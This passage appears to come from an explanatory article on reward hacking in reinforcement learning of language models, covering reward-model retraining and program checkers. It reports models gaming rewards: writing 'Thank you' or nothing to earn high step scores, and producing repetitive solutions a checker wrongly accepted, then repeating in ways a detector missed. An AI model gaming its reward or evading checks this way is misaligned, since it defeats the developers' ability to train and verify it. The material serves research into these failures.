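A stronger penalty limits the damage, but choosing the best row of the table requires knowing the true quality. Another remedy is to keep the learned reward model up to date. *DeepSeekMath* retrained it on the new policy's answers, mixed with 10% older data, and accuracy improved, mostly in the first round. Labeling the answers was easy because a program could check them, but for helpfulness, people would have to compare new answers each time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead feeds the policy's internal activations to the learned reward model, so that its scores can adapt as the policy changes.

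### Do checkable rewards avoid the problem?

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the learned score with a program that checks the result, so there is no learned reward model to drift away from. Gao and colleagues found no improvement from combining such a check with a learned score for the final answer. Checking a few answers can also stabilize training on a learned score. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, even with the minimum rule, the model eventually learned to write "Thank you" or nothing at all, which the process reward model scored highly. In the main experiment, this began at update 270, and checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented it.

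But a checker is also a proxy, and it evaluates only the result. Both the crashes in Li and colleagues' experiments and the decline in step quality that Zhu and colleagues measured happened with rewards that came directly from the environment.

Checkers also make mistakes. In another of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined checked answers with double-weighted step scores, the model began at update 361 to write long, repetitive solutions that the checker accepted as correct. By update 365, training had collapsed. The researchers tried giving no reward to the repetitive solutions they could detect, but this helped little because the model then repeated itself in ways the detector missed.
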